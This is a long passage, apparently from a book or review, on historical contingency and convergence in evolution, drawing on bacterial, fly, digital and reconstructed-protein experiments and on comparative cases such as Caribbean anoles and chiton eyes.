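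### A bacterial dead end and a reversible change in flies

Patton and colleagues showed in an experiment how a useful early change can prevent a better one. *E. coli* can make hair-like fibres called fimbriae, which help it form a film at the liquid's oxygen-rich surface. The fibres take a lot of energy to make, and the laboratory strain's films are too weak to make up for it. Bacteria that lose *fimA*, the gene for the fibres' main component, therefore do better at first. When the researchers deleted the gene and grew the altered strain alongside the original, the altered strain outcompeted it.

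They then let 24 populations evolve for 91 days, or about 215 generations. Twelve lived in narrow tubes and twelve in well-shaken flasks, and half of each twelve had the gene. In the tubes, populations with the gene soon evolved stronger films and colonised the surface. The tube populations without it ended with an average fitness only 1.04 times that of their ancestor, compared with 1.29 to 1.40 times in the other three groups. *E. coli* has 11 other sets of genes for similar fibres, which this strain normally keeps switched off, but none of the populations that needed a replacement switched one on.

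The strain without *fimA* might have improved less because it started closer to the best possible fitness. To check, the researchers competed the evolved populations that had kept the gene against the original strain without it. The evolved populations were fitter, so the strain without *fimA* still had room to improve. Losing *fimA* thus worked like mutation A in the earlier two-peak landscape, but only in the tubes. Films are of little use in shaken flasks, and there the populations evolved similarly with or without the gene.

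The researchers deleted *fimA* themselves, so the experiment shows what follows from losing the gene but not how often bacteria would lose it first. In tubes they probably wouldn't do so often, because in earlier tube experiments that began with the gene intact, all 16 populations evolved mutations that increase fibre production. The fork matters a great deal to any population that loses the gene, but few seem to lose it. And 215 generations is a short time in which to declare a "dead end", given that citrate use took more than 31,000 to evolve.

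Fruit flies gave almost the opposite result. In *Beyond fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) worked with flies descended from one stock. A laboratory had divided the stock hundreds of generations earlier and bred some populations every 10 days and others every 28. The 10-day flies had evolved to develop quickly and die young, and had lost much of their genetic variation. The researchers then switched ten populations from each schedule to the other.

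Both sets of flies evolved to resemble the long-established populations on their new schedule in their death rates at each age and in how long they took to develop. The researchers compared almost 1.4 million variable positions in the genome and found none where the switched flies still differed significantly from the established ones. But the test ignored differences in frequency below 0.3, so it could have missed smaller effects of the flies' history.

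The flies could go back because they had never lost the variants they needed. At 38,227 of the positions that responded to the switch, ordinary sequencing had detected only one variant in all ten of the original 10-day populations. Within 65 generations of the move to the slower schedule, the missing variant had reappeared at every one of those positions in at least six of the ten populations. New mutations were very unlikely to have produced the same variants so often. More intensive sequencing of one 10-day population confirmed that many apparently lost variants had survived at very low frequencies. Arnold and colleagues think selection preserved them, perhaps because variants that are harmful in one respect are helpful in another, but they have not yet established that mechanism.

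The bacteria without *fimA* had no such reserve, because the researchers had removed every copy of the gene. The LTEE's populations also had none, because each began with a single cell. So whether an early change can be undone depends partly on whether the earlier genetic variant survives somewhere in the population.

A population that can return to an earlier state may not take the same route back. Piszkin and Vural (2025), in *Evolutionary Hysteresis*, examined 20 years of samples of a bacterium from a Wisconsin lake. About 65 per cent of the genetic variants that rose and fell with the seasons had different frequencies at the same water temperature, depending on the point in the cycle. Epistasis can cause such a lag. But a lag alone is not evidence of a lasting trap, because their model also produced one without epistasis when conditions changed faster than the population could adapt.

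### Finding the moment when the odds changed

Researchers who evolve computer programs can save every generation and restart from any of them. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes a five-step method: choose an outcome, record the population's history, restart from selected points, measure how often the outcome recurs, and look for moments when its frequency jumps. If restarting from every generation would take too long, researchers can first test widely spaced generations, then test those in the gaps where the odds changed most.

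Ferguson and Lalejini tried this on a simple task, sorting numbers into small, large or neither. They evolved 1,000 populations of 500 programs each for up to 200 generations. Programs that did well on test cases produced more offspring, with random changes to their code. Only three populations evolved a perfect solution, while 529 never passed more than 75 per cent of the test cases. For each successful population, the researchers restarted evolution 100 times from every generation before the solution appeared.

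In one of the three populations, the share of restarts that succeeded rose from 1 per cent at generation 38 to 40 per cent at generation 39, while the best program's score stayed at 75 per cent. The solution appeared only at generation 75. In another population, a rise in the success rate from 5 to 62 per cent coincided with a tiny gain in score, from 75 to 76 per cent. In the third, the success rate also fell at times, and the decisive rise came almost at the end.

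With 100 restarts, a figure of 40 per cent has a sampling error of about five percentage points, so the jump in the first population was real. Its cause is unknown. The lineage that eventually dominated had no new mutation at that moment, so a change elsewhere in the population may have been decisive. To identify the cause, the researchers would need to restart from versions of the population that each have only some of the changes.

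However, the odds must rise at some point in any run chosen because it succeeded. A random starting population had about a 0.3 per cent chance of solving the task, and the chance is 100 per cent once a population has solved it. The timing of the rise is more informative. If the odds stay low until the final mutation, the success needed one rare event. An increase well before then, as happened for citrate, means that some earlier event had made success more likely.

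An early event can make a later outcome more likely even if it is harmful at the time. In a study of digital organisms, Ferguson and colleagues found a harmful mutation that raised the chance of evolving a simple form of learning by 64 percentage points. It occurred 26 steps earlier in the lineage than the mutation that produced the learning.

Digital evolution also lets researchers test every possible starting point of a given length. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They tested all 209 billion programs that are eight instructions long and found 914 that could copy themselves, or about one in 228 million. These belonged to two types with different instruction patterns. When the researchers evolved each of the 914 separately, ten times, only one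 type acquired new abilities, such as performing logical operations. If the first self-copying program in a world was of the other type, its descendants therefore had much poorer prospects.

They then put all 914 into the same population and ran it 200 times. The ancestors of the eventual winners came from a small part of the range of possible programs. Which program arises first may therefore matter a great deal if self-copying programs are so rare that the first has no rivals, and much less if many kinds arise together and compete. Nobody knows which situation better describes the early Earth, and Avida leaves out all of the early Earth's chemistry.

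### Why laboratory results may not carry over to nature

Most of these experiments use very large populations, which makes evolution more repeatable. The population in an LTEE flask grows from roughly 3 million to 300 million cells each day. *E. coli* makes about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA it copies, so any given letter will mutate in some cell about once a month. Selection therefore acts on many of the same mutations in each flask. In a population of a few hundred large animals, a particular useful mutation might not appear for a very long time, and drift would be more likely to eliminate it when it did.

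The environments are also simple and usually constant. Researchers keep them that way so that they can attribute differences to mutation, drift or a history they have chosen, but this excludes many of the events that interested Gould, such as asteroid impacts and the arrival of new predators. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the survivors of a mass extinction would be the same in every replay.

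Even the longest experiment is short by evolutionary standards. Its 82,000 generations would take humans about 2 million years, at 25 years per generation, while the Burgess Shale animals lived roughly half a billion years ago. Longer runs could favour either side, because they give populations more time to escape a trap but also more time for small differences to accumulate.

The lineages in these experiments are nearly always close relatives. Travisano's clones had been apart for only 2,000 generations when they converged on maltose, and they still shared almost all their genes. Since convergence seems to weaken as lineages diverge, such experiments probably overstate how similar distantly related lineages would become. The LTEE's freezers hold nothing older than 1988, so biologists who want to test older forks have to reconstruct ancient proteins or compare wild species that faced the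 same problem independently.

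## Testing the paths evolution did not take, in reconstructed proteins

Biologists can work out the make-up of some of the proteins of an animal that lived 450 million years ago, build them and see how they behave. They can also build related proteins that never existed. For a few proteins, this lets them test which other routes evolution could have taken at an ancient fork and where those routes would have led. Most of this work comes from the laboratory of Joseph Thornton, first at the University of Oregon and later at the University of Chicago.

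### How to rebuild an ancient protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what it does. To reconstruct an ancestral protein, researchers collect the sequences of its descendants from many living species, line them up position by position and infer the family tree that connects them. They then use a statistical model of how readily one amino acid replaces another to calculate the probability of each amino acid at each position in the ancestor. They usually choose the most probable amino acid at each position, synthesise a gene for the resulting sequence and put it into living cells to test the protein.

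If a reconstructed protein has 200 positions and each is 95 per cent certain, it will contain about ten errors on average. Researchers therefore also build a worst-case ancestor that contains all the plausible alternatives at once. *Vestigialization of an Allosteric Switch* reports such a test on an ancient hormone receptor. The worst-case version had 35 alternative amino acids and was two million times less likely to be correct than the most likely sequence, but oestrogen still activated it. Such a test can support a conclusion about what the ancestor did, even though its exact sequence remains uncertain.

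### How one mutation opens the way for another

*Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein* (Gong, Suchard and Bloom, 2013) introduces its experiments with the biologist John Maynard Smith's comparison of protein evolution to a word game. The player changes one letter at a time, and every step must be a word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. The W can become a G only after the D has become an E, because GORD is not a word. For the same reason, the E cannot change back to a D once the W has become a G.

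The same thing can happen with two mutations, as in this invented example.

| Mutations present | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.00 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| A and B | 1.10 |

Without A, mutation B is harmful and selection removes it. With A, it is useful and tends to spread. Biologists call this dependence epistasis, and they call A a permissive mutation because it allows B to spread. A population can lose A without lowering its fitness before B arrives, but afterwards the loss would lower fitness from 1.10 to 0.90. This is entrenchment, in which a change becomes hard to reverse because later changes depend on it.

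Selection could not have favoured A for the sake of B, because A made no difference to fitness when it arose. It must have spread by drift, or because it had some unrelated benefit.

### A hormone receptor that could not easily go back

The glucocorticoid receptor switches genes on when the stress hormone cortisol binds to it. Its ancestor responded to several hormones, but only weakly to cortisol. Ortlund, Bridgham and colleagues (2007), in *Crystal structure of an ancient protein*, rebuilt that ancestor, which is about 450 million years old, and identified the mutations that made its descendant specific to cortisol. Five of them changed the receptor's function, but the ancestor stopped working when the researchers introduced only those five. Two others were permissive, like A in the example: they had no detectable effect on the ancestor, but adding the five to them produced a working cortisol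 receptor.

Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, then tried to reverse the change. They took a version of the receptor from 40 million years later, which differed from the ancestor at 37 positions, and restored the ancestral amino acids at the seven positions responsible for the change. The resulting receptor did not respond to any hormone. Five other mutations had prevented a response, and reversing those as well restored nearly all of the ancestral sensitivity.

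These five later mutations behaved like B. They damaged the receptor if they came before the two largest function-switching changes, but were neutral or slightly helpful afterwards. Reversing them first did not improve the old function, and in most cases made the receptor worse. Selection for the old function therefore could not restore it through successive improvements along the direct route, the only one Bridgham and colleagues tested. Other mutations might open an indirect route, or restore the old function through a different mechanism.

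If many other mutations could have done the job of the two permissive ones, evolution needed less luck to find one that worked. Harms and Thornton (2014), in *Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, looked for such alternatives by adding random mutations to a version of the ancestor that had been broken by the five function-switching changes. Among about 3,660 variants, they found four repairs as strong as the historical pair. But all four disrupted the original ancestor, so none was likely to have arisen before the five changes. A permissive mutation had to strengthen exactly the parts of the receptor that the five changes weakened, without switching the receptor on permanently, and it had to fit both the old shape and the new one.

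Harms and Thornton conclude that fewer than one variant in 3,660 is permissive. That is a little too confident, since finding none in a sample of this size is compatible with a rate of about three in 3,660. A larger limitation is that the library contained 71 per cent of the single changes within easy reach but only 1,802 of roughly a million possible pairs, and the historical solution was a pair. If one pair in 10,000 were permissive, there would be about a hundred permissive pairs. Harms and Thornton accept that other combinations may exist, but argue that each would need several lucky changes. The experiment is good evidence that easily reached alternatives were scarce, but it does not establish how many alternatives there were in total.

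### Hundreds of other ways to recognise the same DNA

Steroid receptors have a separate part that attaches to DNA, and its history looks quite different. An early ancestor recognised one short DNA sequence, and a descendant evolved to recognise another. Eleven permissive mutations first made the protein bind DNA more tightly, and three mutations where it touches the DNA then changed which sequence it recognised.

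Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017), in *Alternate evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, built all 160,000 combinations (20⁴) of the 20 amino acids at four key positions in the protein and tested them in yeast cells that glowed when the protein bound the DNA. Besides the combination that evolved historically, 828 others bound the new DNA sequence at least as well and did not bind the old one. The historical combination was three steps from the ancestor, and 64 of the others could be reached in three steps or fewer, with a working protein at every step.

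The researchers also treated every variant that performed the old function as a possible starting point. More than 90 per cent of them could reach the new function in three steps or fewer, so access to the function hardly depended on where evolution began, but which solutions were within easy reach did. Even the most accessible solution was within three steps of fewer than a third of the starting points, and most pairs of starting points had no easily reached solutions in common.

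The 11 permissive mutations mattered because they made many variants bind more tightly at once. Without them, there were only about a twentieth as many solutions, the shortest route from the ancestor took five steps, and more than a quarter of the starting points had no route at all. In the cortisol receptor, by contrast, a permissive mutation had to meet much narrower requirements. The degree of contingency can evidently differ between two parts of the same kind of protein.

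All living descendants of this receptor have kept the historical solution, so a biologist who compared only them might infer that no other would work. Starr and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that later mutations may have entrenched that solution, much as typists' training helped to keep QWERTY in place. The historical solution may also have had some advantage that their experiment missed.

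Epistasis can also open routes. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* reports that interactions between pairs of positions bring proteins with different functions closer together in sequence, which greatly increases the number of single mutations that can switch a protein from one DNA target to another.

### Replaying evolution from six proteins

The survey mapped possible routes but did not test which ones evolution would take. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (Xie, Pu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by evolving proteins from the BCL-2 family, which help control whether a cell destroys itself. Some members bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only BID.

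The researchers started from six proteins, some ancestral and some human. They selected for the loss of NOXA binding in three and for its gain in the other three, running four replays from each protein. They put each protein's gene into a virus that could multiply well only if the protein bound the right partners. After four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction, the proteins in all 24 runs had evolved the required function.

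Of the 100 mutations that became reasonably common, however, 73 appeared in only one run. On average, two runs that started from the same protein differed in 78 per cent of the mutations they acquired, and two that started from different proteins differed in 92 per cent. Chance alone was therefore enough to make most of the mutations differ, even between runs with the same starting protein.

To separate chance from history, Xie and colleagues measured how often two randomly drawn sequences differ at a variable position. On average, chance raised this variation by 30 per cent, and history raised it by a further 80 per cent. For example, if sequences drawn from one run differed 20 per cent of the time, those drawn from several runs with the same starting protein would differ 26 per cent of the time, and those from runs with different starting proteins 47 per cent. The effect of history grew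 with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, but the effect of chance did not. For proteins as distantly related as human BCL-2 and MCL-1, whose common ancestor existed before the earliest animals diverged, history had about three times the effect of chance.

Epistasis was the cause. When the researchers moved successful sets of mutations from one starting protein into another, 11 of the 12 transfers failed. The one that worked was between the two most similar proteins.

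The two surveys of alternatives suggest that many routes lead to the same function, but that the route taken becomes hard to leave once later changes depend on it. Researchers can look for the same pattern elsewhere.

The pattern has at least one exception. Two versions of human BCL-2 had evolved in the laboratory to bind both partners, as human MCL-1 does. When Xie and colleagues selected for binding NOXA alone, a trait that never evolved in nature, MCL-1 evolved it easily and both BCL-2 versions died out. Proteins that do the same job can therefore differ in what they can evolve to do next.

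### How quickly a mutation's effect becomes unpredictable

If the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the protein, a measurement made today will become less reliable as the protein changes. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, measured how quickly this happens. They studied the DNA-binding part of nine steroid and related receptors, seven ancestral and two present-day, spanning 700 million years of evolution. In each, they tested all 19 possible amino acid replacements at all 76 positions, or 1,444 mutations per protein.

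Sixty per cent of the mutations had significantly different effects in different proteins, and 22 per cent were helpful in some and harmful in others. Most of the effects that changed did so gradually and in no preferred direction, like a random walk. Each amino acid replacement during evolution altered the effects of about 60 possible mutations, usually slightly.

Park and colleagues summarise the decay with a memory half-life. They use r², which is the share of the variation in mutations' effects in one protein that can be predicted from their effects in another. If two proteins differ at a fraction d of their positions and the half-life is h, then approximately

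r² = 0.5^(d/h).

With a half-life of 20 per cent, r² falls to 0.5 when the proteins differ at 20 per cent of positions and to 0.25 when they differ at 40 per cent. The half-lives varied greatly.

| Memory | Half-life | Share of mutations | r² between the ancestral steroid receptor and the human glucocorticoid receptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Under 50% | About a quarter | 0.10 |
| Medium | 50–200% | 20% | 0.68 |
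| Long | Over 200% | 54% | 0.98 |

Half-lives above 100 per cent are projections, since two proteins can't differ at more than 100 per cent of their positions. The long-memory group probably also includes the many mutations that destroy the protein in every version. Only 5 per cent of all mutations were non-destructive and had effects that didn't vary significantly. Much of what stays predictable is therefore which mutations will ruin the protein, and it is much harder to predict which ones evolution might use.

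Of the short-memory mutations that were acceptable in the ancestral steroid receptor, 90 per cent became unacceptable in at least one descendant. Of those that were unacceptable at first, 55 per cent later became acceptable. A biologist who studied only the mutations that spread would miss most of those that were acceptable at some point. But predictability decays regularly enough that biologists can judge how far to trust a prediction about a mutation by measuring its effects in several related proteins.

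### Where the route leaves no trace

Experiments can test only a tiny share of possible proteins, so researchers have begun to use statistical models trained on thousands of related natural sequences. Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models*, review this work. In the type of model they concentrate on, the score of a sequence s is

φ(s) = Σ hᵢ(sᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ).

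The first sum adds up how well each amino acid suits its position. The second adds up how well each pair of amino acids works together, and so represents epistasis. A high score means that the sequence resembles those that have survived in nature. A simulated protein can then evolve by random mutations, with high-scoring changes more likely to persist.

Netti and Weigt (2026), in *Reconstructability of evolutionary intermediates in generative epistatic landscapes*, used such simulations to test how much of a route can be recovered from its two ends. They recorded the start, midpoint and end of many simulated histories, then tried to predict the midpoint from the other two. The ends contained a good deal of information about the route when few mutations were acceptable, but that information disappeared when many were, because so many routes were interchangeable.

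Unlike the marble in a bowl, these simulated histories can end in many places, yet knowing where one ended reveals little about its midpoint. Two events carry the same amount of information about each other. So if the end of a history carries no information about its midpoint once the start is known, the midpoint made no difference to where the history ended. In such regions, an early fork in the sequence has no lasting effect.

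Netti and Weigt also found that choosing the most likely amino acid at each position gave the most accurate single guess, but the resulting sequences scored unrealistically well. Reconstructions of real ancestors may have a similar bias, which is another reason to test several plausible versions.

In a second simulation study, *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) question how common entrenchment is. They argue that earlier simulations let proteins evolve sequences unsuited to their particular job. In their own simulations, they allowed only changes that kept a protein's score within the range seen in the same protein across living vertebrates. About 98 per cent of single reversals to an ancestral amino acid also kept the score within that range. They suggest that strong entrenchment is a sign of something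 other than neutral change, such as adaptation to a new function.

That fits the cortisol receptor, which acquired a new function, but is harder to reconcile with Park and colleagues, who attribute the gradual drift in mutations' effects to a neutral process. The difference may lie partly in the proteins. Park's proteins had diverged further and included receptors with different functions, while the simulations kept each protein close to one function. The same score also determined which changes the simulations allowed and whether reversing them counted as harmful. Bisardi and colleagues warn that a higher score doesn't reliably mean higher fitness, so a reversal that looks harmless in the model could still harm an animal.

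### How far the protein evidence reaches

Much of this evidence comes from steroid receptors, which Thornton's group chose because their functions had changed in interesting ways. Proteins that have done the same job throughout their history might show less contingency. In a University of Chicago account of the 2022 study, Thornton nevertheless described present-day genes in general as the result of "a particular cascade of random but consequential chance events".

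Other proteins support part of that claim. Gong and colleagues rebuilt every step of a 39-mutation path taken by an influenza protein. Several of the mutations were harmful when introduced into the original protein, but they had spread in the virus without apparent harm because stabilising mutations came before or alongside them. *Epistasis and evolution*, a review, describes similar measurements on coronavirus spike proteins, but notes that such studies still cover few genetic backgrounds. However, *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* examined an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics and found that some of its epistasis could be recovered from distant relatives, so the interactions behind it must have lasted a long time. Dependence on context looks widespread, but nobody yet knows whether the rate of decay in steroid receptors is typical.

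A more basic difficulty is that these experiments measured how proteins perform in the laboratory, not how they affect an animal's survival. Starr tested binding to two DNA sequences in yeast cells, whereas a receptor in an animal must find its targets across a whole genome. Some of the 828 alternatives might have failed in an animal, which would make the historical outcome less arbitrary than it looks. Xie's experiment may instead have understated the role of chance, because it used huge populations, as the bacterial replays did, and strong selection.

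*Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli Harboring an Ancient Translation Protein* makes the related point that test-tube measurements may not explain why a protein evolved along one path and not another. In that study, researchers put an ancient protein into living bacteria and let them evolve. Doing the same with the alternative steroid receptors would mean breeding animals for many generations, and those animals would still live in a modern environment and have modern versions of all their other proteins.

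## Comparing species that faced the same problem separately

Experiments on bacteria and reconstructed proteins leave out most of what happens to a whole animal or plant over millions of years. Biologists can study that by finding separate lineages that faced the same problem in the wild and treating each as a rough replay of evolution. Nobody controlled the starting points or environments of these replays, so two lineages can resemble each other for several reasons.

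### Counting origins, failures and coincidences

Biologists first state how broadly they are defining the trait, because the definition affects how many origins they count. Light-sensitive spots, for example, have evolved far more often than eyes with lenses. They then map the trait onto a family tree. If every species with the trait sits on one branch, it probably evolved once, but if those species sit on several branches whose common ancestors lacked it, it evolved several times. The tree should come from other evidence, usually DNA, because a tree based on the trait itself would group together species that evolved it separately and hide the convergence.

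Lineages that faced the problem without evolving the trait should also be counted, but they are harder to interpret. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) point out in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* that a failure to converge is not necessarily evidence of contingency. The lineage may have been unlucky, or its surroundings may have differed in some unmeasured way.

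Some resemblance would also arise by chance. If 20 lineages each ended up at random with one of 100 equally likely body shapes, the chance of at least one match would be 87 per cent, because there are 190 pairs that could match. With 10,000 possible shapes, it would be about 2 per cent. A detailed match is therefore better evidence than a vague one, but only if the researcher decides in advance what has to match. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* repeats a warning from the biologist Tristan Stayton that the more traits a study includes, the likelier it is to find convergence in some subset of them.

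In *Is convergence surprising?*, Stayton simulated traits changing at random along the branches of family trees and compared the results with measurements of real lizard skulls, including a case of convergence among plant-eaters. Random change could produce as much convergence as the real skulls had. Diet may still explain why the plant-eaters' skulls are alike, but the amount of resemblance is not enough to show that it does. Evidence that the shared shape helps a lizard bite through leaves would be more useful.

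Stayton later proposed two simple measures in *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution*. The first is the share of a past difference between two lineages that evolution has since removed. If they were once 10 units apart and are now 4 apart, they have closed 60 per cent of the gap. The second counts the lineages that have independently entered a given range of forms. Researchers can compare either figure with the results of random simulations on the same evolutionary tree.

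### Lizards on four islands

The best-known natural replay involves anoles, a group of mostly small lizards. About 140 species live on Caribbean islands, more than three quarters of them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. On each of these four islands, different species specialise in different parts of the vegetation, and species that use the same part look much the same from one island to the next. Species that perch near the base of a tree trunk have long legs, which presumably help them jump down and chase insects, while twig-dwelling species are slender and have short legs for moving carefully along narrow perches.

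Each type might have evolved once and then spread between islands, or evolved separately on each. Losos, Jackman and colleagues used DNA to test this in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (1998). Biologists usually recognise six types, so if each had evolved only once, the family tree would need five changes from one type to another. The tree that best fitted the DNA data needed at least 17. Trees with 15 or 16 changes fitted about as well, but the researchers could rule out any with fewer. With two possible exceptions, lizards of the same type on different islands were not close relatives. In 2013 Luke Mahler, Losos and others compared the lizards' body shapes with simulations and found more convergence than random evolution would produce.

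The islands do not match completely. Jamaica, for example, has no grass-dwelling specialist. The same type has also rarely evolved twice on one island. Losos and colleagues think the most likely reason is that once one lineage occupies a habitat, such as twigs, its competition makes it hard for another to move in. If so, luck may have determined which lineage became the twig specialist on a given island, even though some lineage was likely to.

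Anoles from the islands also colonised the American mainland. They diversified widely there, but in different ways from their island ancestors, and they fared better than the anoles already on the mainland. An anole ancestor is therefore not enough to produce the island set of specialists, and arriving first does not always keep later arrivals out.

Losos and colleagues presented the four islands as four replays of Gould's tape that ended alike. In an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998*, Losos recalled that Gould accepted the result but thought the example too recent and too constrained to test his idea, which concerned the origin of animal body plans. Gould's objection is fair, because every island's replay began with an anole. Losos also concluded in a later review that such repeated diversification is rare and usually involves close relatives that disperse poorly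 and live on islands or in lakes in the same region.

### One food supply, several ways to reach it

When the starting animals are less alike, the same opportunity can lead to very different results. Grubs that live inside wood are good food for any animal that can get them out. Woodpeckers chisel through the bark with their bills and pull out the grubs with their long tongues. Madagascar has no woodpeckers, but it has the aye-aye, a lemur that taps on branches and listens for hollow tunnels. It gnaws into the wood with front teeth that never stop growing, then hooks out the grub with a very thin middle finger.

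New Guinea has no woodpeckers either, and there striped possums tear into wood with their teeth and pull out grubs with an elongated fourth finger. In the Galápagos, the woodpecker finch uses a twig or cactus spine held in its bill. In all these places some animal came to specialise in grubs, but how it reaches them depends on its ancestor. A bird could hardly have evolved the aye-aye's finger, because its forelimbs were already wings. The two mammals are only distantly related but evolved much the same tools. However, people picked these examples because they are striking. A fair count would also include forests with plenty of grubs and no woodpeckers where no such specialist evolved.

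Lineages may also differ even when one lineage's solution would have worked for another. In several groups of fish, females prefer large males, and males have evolved ornaments that make them look bigger, such as the swordtail's "sword", a long extension of the tail fin, and the sailfin molly's enlarged back fin. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (Ord 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed female mollies videos of males of their own species with a sword digitally added. The females preferred these males. Female tastes therefore don't seem to explain why mollies lack swords, although the experiment could not show whether a sword would make a molly slower or easier for predators to catch.

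Ord notes that surprisingly few cases of convergence in animal signals are well established. Such convergence may be uncommon, or biologists may not have looked hard enough for it.

### How slits in the shell shaped the eyes of chitons

To identify a fork in nature, biologists need several lineages that started out similar and lived in similar places but then evolved differently. Chitons come unusually close to meeting these conditions. They are flat molluscs that cling to rocks in shallow water, protected by eight shell plates. All chitons have microscopic sense organs in their shells, called aesthetes, which can detect light but do not provide vision. Some also have one of two kinds of eyes in their shells.

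A chiton may have hundreds of shell eyes, each up to about 0.15 millimetres across with a lens made of the mineral aragonite. Eyespots are much smaller, and a chiton may have thousands. According to UCSB Marine Science Institute's *Unraveling the Mystery of Chiton Visual Systems*, each eyespot works more like a single pixel. Both systems let the animal see shapes.

Varney, Speiser and colleagues (2024) found in *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems* that chitons had evolved vision at least four times, twice with eyespots and twice with shell eyes, each time from an ancestor that had only aesthetes. Dan Speiser had instead expected a steady progression from aesthetes to eyespots to shell eyes, he told Quanta Magazine for *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024).

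Chitons with the two kinds of eye also differ in their shells. In most chitons, nerves from the sense organs leave each plate through slits along its edge. The researchers counted the slits in the front plate.

| Lineage | Kind of eye | Slits in the front plate | When the eyes evolved (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schizochiton* | Shell eyes | 7 | 250–200 |
| *Acanthopleura*, *Tonicia* and relatives | Shell eyes | About 8 in their common ancestor | 150–100 |
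| *Chiton* | Eyespots | 14 or more | 75–25 |
| *Callochiton* and relatives | Eyespots | More than 16 | Perhaps as early as 260 |

The number of slits counts as a fork only if it changed before the eyes evolved, as it apparently did in the *Chiton* lineage. The ancestor that *Chiton* shared with its closest relatives probably had 12 or 13 slits, up from eight or nine in earlier chitons, but no eyespots. Those relatives still have 13 to 16 slits and no eyespots, and one species on the first branch within *Chiton* has 14 slits and no eyespots. The extra slits therefore did not evolve to serve eyes. In the *Callochiton* lineage the order is unknown, because every living species examined has eyespots.

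Extra slits did not guarantee vision either. Lineages that evolved shell eyes or eyespots also tended to have more densely packed aesthetes. Varney and colleagues conclude that denser aesthetes made vision possible, while the number of slits determined which kind of eye could evolve. When they plotted 37 species by aesthete density and number of slits, they found a wide gap between chitons with shell eyes and those with eyespots, and no species with an intermediate system.

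Differences in environment are an unlikely explanation, since chitons with different kinds of eye can live on the same rock. But four origins make a small sample. If two lineages had many slits and two had few, and two of the four evolved each kind of eye by chance, the eyes would still match the slits perfectly one time in six. Measuring more species from the same four lineages doesn't make the sample larger, because species within a lineage inherit both slits and eyes from a common ancestor.

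The case for a fork therefore depends heavily on the order of events in *Chiton* and on the mechanism. Thousands of eyespots would plausibly need more exits for their nerves, but it is less clear why extra slits should prevent a chiton from evolving shell eyes. The researchers infer that they do mainly because no known chiton with the extra slits has shell eyes. Even so, this is the clearest natural example of an early difference that sent similar animals down separate routes. The routes still converged in a broader sense, because all four lineages evolved vision.

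### Why a few distant matches can outweigh dozens of close ones

The philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) argue in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that biologists on Conway Morris's side have treated all convergences as equally good evidence against Gould. Gould himself expected some lineages to evolve similar traits because they had inherited the same developmental machinery, which could easily have been different. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition". The crustaceans' feeding limbs are one example, and they count the anoles as another. The anole specialists on all four islands evolved from nearly the same starting body, so their similarity does not show what would have evolved from a different one.

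They judge how much a convergence counts against Gould by how detailed the resemblance is, how little relevant machinery the lineages share, and how widespread the necessary conditions are. Mimicry of ants has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, and flowers adapted to pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but the first requires ants and the second requires beetles. Ears with a vibrating drum are better evidence because they evolved many times in insects and also in vertebrates, which build them very differently, and because sound exists wherever there is air or water.

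Conway Morris's best cases involve distant relatives too. Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image on a retina, but their common ancestor had nothing so elaborate. Naked mole-rats live in colonies with a breeding queen and non-breeding workers, as ants do. Some ants and termites grow fungus for food, much as people grow crops.

Gould objected that the eyes of distantly related animals are less independent than they look. The gene *Pax-6* helps start eye development in both insects and vertebrates, which inherited it from a common ancestor. Powell and Mariscal reply that the gene starts this process but doesn't determine the features that make two eyes alike. Insects' compound eyes and vertebrates' camera eyes both depend on the gene, yet they have different structures.

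Conway Morris answers arguments from shared parts by saying that available parts readily evolve new uses. Different lineages, for example, evolved transparent lenses using different proteins, many of which originally did other jobs, so a lineage that lacked one protein would probably have used another. This argument is weaker for the light-sensitive cell, which may have evolved only once. Powell and Mariscal therefore regard complex eyes as highly repeatable once such cells exist, but leave open whether the cells were likely to evolve.

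That qualification shows a problem with their scheme. To classify a case as Gouldian repetition, we must already know that the inherited machinery could easily have been different, and Gould and Conway Morris often disagree about that. The scheme is useful for identifying weak evidence, but it can't show how likely the machinery was to evolve in the first place.

Another problem is that most lineages with simple eyespots, about 70 of them, have never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal think this matters little, because the dispute is about whether an outcome would appear at all if the history of life were replayed. If each of 500 lineages had an independent 1 per cent chance of evolving such an eye, at least one would do so in more than 99 per cent of replays. But the chances may not be independent. If they all depended on a light-sensitive cell that evolved in only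 half of replays, the figure would fall to about half, and adding lineages could not raise it above 50 per cent.

### What makes evolution more likely to repeat itself

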